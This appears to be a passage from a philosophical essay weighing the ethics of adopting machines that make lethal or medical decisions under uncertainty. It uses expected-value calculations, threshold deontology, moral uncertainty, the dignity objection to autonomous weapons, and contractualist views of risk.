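*Threshold deontology* is less strict. It holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but that a large enough benefit can justify them. One version forbids killing an innocent person unless that would save at least 1,000 others. Suppose that saving 15 lives a year is enough to override the dignity wrong. The machine in the first example saves 20 if the claim is true, but only 4 in expectation, so whether using it is justified depends on how lives that may not be saved count toward the threshold.

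The moral comparison can't depend on how many lives the machine would actually save, because nobody knows that when choosing. In Frank Jackson's best-known example, Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will bring partial relief. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would work better.

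Two other rules use only what the decision-maker knows. One permits the machine if its expected saving is at least 15. The other permits it if it is more likely than not to save at least 15.

| Machine | Expected lives saved a year | Chance of saving at least 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to save 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 per cent chance of saving 20, otherwise costs 20 | 4 | 60 |
| 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000, otherwise makes no difference | 20 | 1 |

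The rule about expected lives permits the last machine, despite a 99 per cent chance that it wrongs people for nothing. The rule about likelihood permits the middle machine, despite a 40 per cent chance that it kills 20 more people a year. A cautious threshold deontologist could require a machine to satisfy both rules, and only the first machine would qualify.

Demanding near-certainty creates problems too. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers whether killing should have to meet a standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", and concludes that the obstacles are insurmountable. A 95 per cent standard would reject a machine with a 94 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people but accept one with a 95 per cent chance of saving 15.

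The threshold should also be a ratio of lives saved to wrongs, because almost any machine would pass a fixed number of lives if people counted for long enough. An expected saving of 4 lives a year adds up to 20 over five years, which is above a threshold of 15, but by then the machine has also decided five times as many cases.

Jill's safe drug has a counterpart here too. Suppose that a hospital gives the machine only the cases it handles most reliably, and that this saves 12 lives a year if the claim is true and loses 4 if it is false. At a credence of 0.6, the expected saving is 7.2 − 1.6 = 5.6 lives, compared with 4 for full adoption and none for refusal. Limited use is therefore the best choice on the evidence, even though either full adoption or refusal will look better in hindsight. The machine also decides about fewer people than it would under full adoption, which should matter at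 least somewhat to anyone except an absolutist.

### Uncertainty about which moral view is right

Many people aren't sure whether a machine's decision wrongs anyone. One way to handle moral doubt is to treat it like factual doubt and weight each view by its probability, which *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls maximising expected choiceworthiness. Let *q* be the probability a person gives to the dignity objection being right, and *D* how bad the wrong would be if it is, measured in deaths a year. Under this approach, the machine is worth adopting if 40*p* − 20 is more than *q* × *D*. For someone who gives the objection a one-in-four chance and thinks the wrong would be as bad as 40 deaths a year, *q* × *D* is 10, the figure used in the first example.

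The less confident a person is in the machine's accuracy, the less confident they need to be in the dignity objection to justify refusing the machine. If the machine is certain to save 20 lives and *D* is 40, they need a credence above 50 per cent in the objection. If their credence in the accuracy claim is only 60 per cent, a credence above 10 per cent in the objection is enough. A person who thinks the objection is probably mistaken can therefore still have good reason to act on it while the evidence of accuracy is weak.

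Absolute views cause trouble for this method. If the wrong is infinitely bad, a credence of one in a million is enough to forbid the machine whatever the evidence, so a person's decision depends entirely on the view they find least believable. Someone could also give a tiny credence to an absolute duty to rescue people, and with infinities on both sides the method would give no answer. Tarsney's method avoids the infinities, but his simplest case assumes that one option is certainly innocent, and refusing a machine that would save 20 people a year is not.

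There is also no obvious way to decide that a wrong on one moral theory equals 40 deaths on another. Some philosophers deny that moral doubt should affect what we ought to do. They would say that if machine killing is wrong, an officer who doubts that it is wrong has no more right to order it than one who is sure. Tarsney disagrees. He compares a person who can't remember whether they made a promise with one who remembers agreeing while on strong painkillers and doesn't know whether that counts. Both seem to have the same reason to be careful. This is similar to the position of two officers, one unsure whether the machine made the decision and the other unsure whether that matters.

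### How clear is the dignity wrong?

Someone's credence in the dignity objection should depend on how good the arguments for it are. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argued that the objection was a strange basis for a law, though he did not try to refute it. He expected armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch easily between operating alone and under remote control. When such a weapon killed somebody, only its operator would know whether a machine had made the decision. Everyone else could say only that the victim's dignity might have been violated.

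Baker conceded that an unseen wrong is still a wrong, such as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But he argued that the laws of war are practical rules, mostly about physical harm, and that states are more likely to obey rules of that kind. He also drew on the historian of ideas Remy Debes, who found that hardly anyone used the word "dignity" for the equal worth of all people before 1850. The word is absent from the American Declaration of Independence, and became prominent only with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. In its written submissions to the UN talks, China raised almost every ethical objection to these weapons except the one about dignity.

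The argument about invisibility is good evidence that a ban would be hard to enforce, though a treaty could require weapons to record which mode they were in. It is weak evidence about how serious the wrong is, because wrongful deaths are often hard to see as well. Airwars and the US military disagree widely about how many civilians American strikes have killed in Somalia, but nobody concludes from this that killing civilians might not be wrong. As for history, the idea of dignity may be much older than the term, since abolitionists condemned slavery without using the word.

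Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives a fuller account of what the wrong would be. He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at them as a person. A soldier deciding whether somebody is a combatant at least recognises that they might have a right to be left alone. When a machine chooses its own target, nobody seems to have recognised this, however reliably the machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

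Sparrow then raises the best objection to his own argument. If the machine is only a tool, the person who launches it is the killer, and that person can have the required attitude toward the people it will kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is inside, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Many people are uneasy about those weapons, but not all of them clearly violate the ethics of war.

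So Sparrow falls back on what using the weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity. (This is also an awkward case for Baker, since the rule is settled and isn't about physical harm.) What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cites a survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill. He takes this to mean that most people see being killed by a robot as being treated like vermin. He admits that a case based on convention is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it is enough to support a ban.

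That makes part of the objection testable. The people in the survey may have been hostile because they expected robots to kill the wrong people. Researchers could ask about a machine known to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. If the hostility disappeared, it was not about respect, but if it remained, Sparrow's interpretation would be much more secure.

Others doubt that there is a definite wrong to weigh. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban haven't agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. Sparrow's examples show how hard it is to find one, because cruise missiles and landmines also kill strangers whom nobody has looked at. A post on the ICRC's blog quotes an attempt by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who distinguish machines that kill by accident from machines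 programmed to kill. This distinction doesn't account for landmines, which people also design to kill, but it does explain why few people think a driverless car insults the pedestrian it hits. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks why a machine's decision should violate dignity at all.

Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise weapons might reduce violations of dignity, because imprecise ones have left people to die slowly and in degrading conditions. This is a different sense of dignity from the one Heyns uses. He objects to who or what makes the decision to kill, and a quicker, less degrading death doesn't answer that objection.

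An unclear objection deserves some weight, but less than a clear one. If someone first judges a wrong to be as bad as 10 deaths, then decides there is only an even chance that the objection makes sense, they should count the wrong as 5 deaths. This lowers the credence needed to adopt the machine from 0.75 to 0.625.

### Why doubt about accuracy doesn't strengthen the objection

In the first table, the wrong to dignity has a weight of 10 at every level of credence. Doubt about the machine's accuracy changes only the expected number of lives saved. Below a credence of 0.5, the machine is expected to kill more people than the humans do, so even someone who gives dignity no weight should refuse it. Above 0.75, the expected lives saved outweigh the wrong to dignity. The dignity objection therefore changes the decision only when credence is between 0.5 and 0.75.

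The objection that a machine is inaccurate is easy to confuse with the objection that using it would wrong people even if it were accurate, since both count against the machine and the same people often make both. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners against relying on the argument that these weapons can't tell civilians from combatants, because it implies that the weapons will be acceptable once they can. They recommend putting dignity first. Evidence that a machine is inaccurate is a good reason not to use it, but it doesn't show whether an accurate machine would wrong anybody.

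Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is worse if the killer took a bigger risk of doing so, partly because taking that risk shows less regard for the victim's standing. If he is right, the death toll understates the wrong done to each civilian killed when an army uses a machine it has good reason to distrust. But the same is true when soldiers fire without checking. The extra wrong comes from recklessness, so it gives no reason to prefer a reckless human to a careful machine.

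Sparrow also objects to the standard of doing better than humans. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, he argues, that doesn't excuse someone who negligently kills two. We can demand perfection of soldiers because they could always have held their fire. He thinks only people who care about nothing but the number of dead civilians could defend using a machine that is bound to make mistakes. This argument is persuasive for the soldier who pulls the trigger, but less so for a commander. Sending soldiers is also bound to lead to mistakes, so the commander has to choose between two expected rates of error.

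### Small gains and large ones

A well-supported small gain can be worth more than a poorly supported large one. Suppose one machine has a 95 per cent chance of saving 10 lives a year and a 5 per cent chance of causing 10 extra deaths, while another has a 55 per cent chance of saving 50 lives and a 45 per cent chance of causing 50 extra deaths. On average, the first would save 9 lives a year and the second 5. If each machine would also violate people's dignity, and that wrong were as bad as 7 deaths a year, only the first would be worth adopting.

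The comparison depends on how each machine would perform if the claim about it were false. If the second machine would still match the humans, its expected saving would be 27.5 lives, far more than the first machine's. With the original figures, and leaving dignity aside, a perfect study of the second machine would save an expected 22.5 lives a year, compared with half a life for a study of the first. A hospital that could afford only one trial should adopt the first machine and study the second.

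### Doubt about the humans

The figure of 100 deaths caused by humans is also an estimate, and in principle doubt about it matters just as much. Suppose we know that a machine causes 95 deaths a year, but humans might cause either 80 or 120, with equal probability. Ignoring dignity, we would expect the machine to save 5 lives a year. If we first measured how many deaths humans cause, we would adopt the machine only if the answer was 120. That gives a 50% chance of saving 25 lives a year, or 12.5 on average. Measuring first would therefore save an expected 7.5 more lives a year, and may be much cheaper than another trial of the machine.

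Uncertainty leaves the expected saving unchanged if it is equal in both directions, but often it isn't. For example, correcting for unreported crashes makes human drivers look worse, while letting physicians use references made them look better in Microsoft's study.

People who dislike risk may care about the uncertainty itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2017 that when we decide on someone's behalf, we should use that person's own attitude to risk. A cautious patient might then prefer the decider with the better-measured record, even if the expected risk is slightly higher. Caution could therefore favour a machine whose errors have been counted over a doctor whose errors have not, although it is usually taken to favour humans because they are familiar.

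### The complaint of the people exposed

Somebody subjected to an untested machine may have a complaint even if the machine turns out to be better than the humans. Similarly, Jill would deserve blame for prescribing drug B even if it happened to be the cure, because she would have gambled with her patient's life.

The strength of people's complaint against using a machine in place of soldiers depends on the evidence available at the time. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people in a city of a million, that the machine would wrongly kill either 80 or 120, and that the risk falls equally on everyone. If the probability of the lower figure is 0.6 on the evidence, the machine lowers each person's expected risk from 100 in a million to 96. If the probability is 0.4, the machine raises the risk to 104, and everyone in the city can complain of that even if it then kills only 80. At 0.6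 the complaint is weaker, but it remains if the army could have tested the machine further and didn't.

Some philosophers judge an act by whether any individual could reasonably object to it. They disagree about whether to consider objections beforehand, when each person faces only a risk, or afterwards, when some people are dead. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes the worry behind this approach, that adding up everyone's gains and losses treats separate people as if they were one. If the machine killed a child whom soldiers would have spared, the child's family could object afterwards, and the survival of 20 other people would not comfort them. But if their objection were always decisive, the families of those 20 could object just as strongly to using soldiers instead.

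*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post about a paper by the philosopher Kowalczyk, shows how odd it can be to protect people against their own wishes. Three people are inside suitcases, one on top of a railway track and two on the bottom. Pushing the top one off would kill that person and save the other two. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, and all three would want it. A rule against killing still forbids the push. Similarly, a rule against machine decisions could forbid a decision that every civilian in a town would choose.

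Patients who understand the evidence can decide for themselves whether to accept the machine. Sparrow doubts that civilians in a war zone can choose as freely. He argues that if an army makes them choose between its robots and its poorly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds, their preference for the robots is close to coerced, because the army creates both dangers. Their preference may be rational, but it doesn't give the army permission to use the robots.

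The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Exposing civilians to the risk might meet this condition if the machine really is more accurate. Exposing enemy soldiers would not, because a more accurate weapon doesn't benefit the people it is meant to kill. Sparrow's argument is mainly about those soldiers, and a lower civilian death toll doesn't answer a complaint on their behalf.
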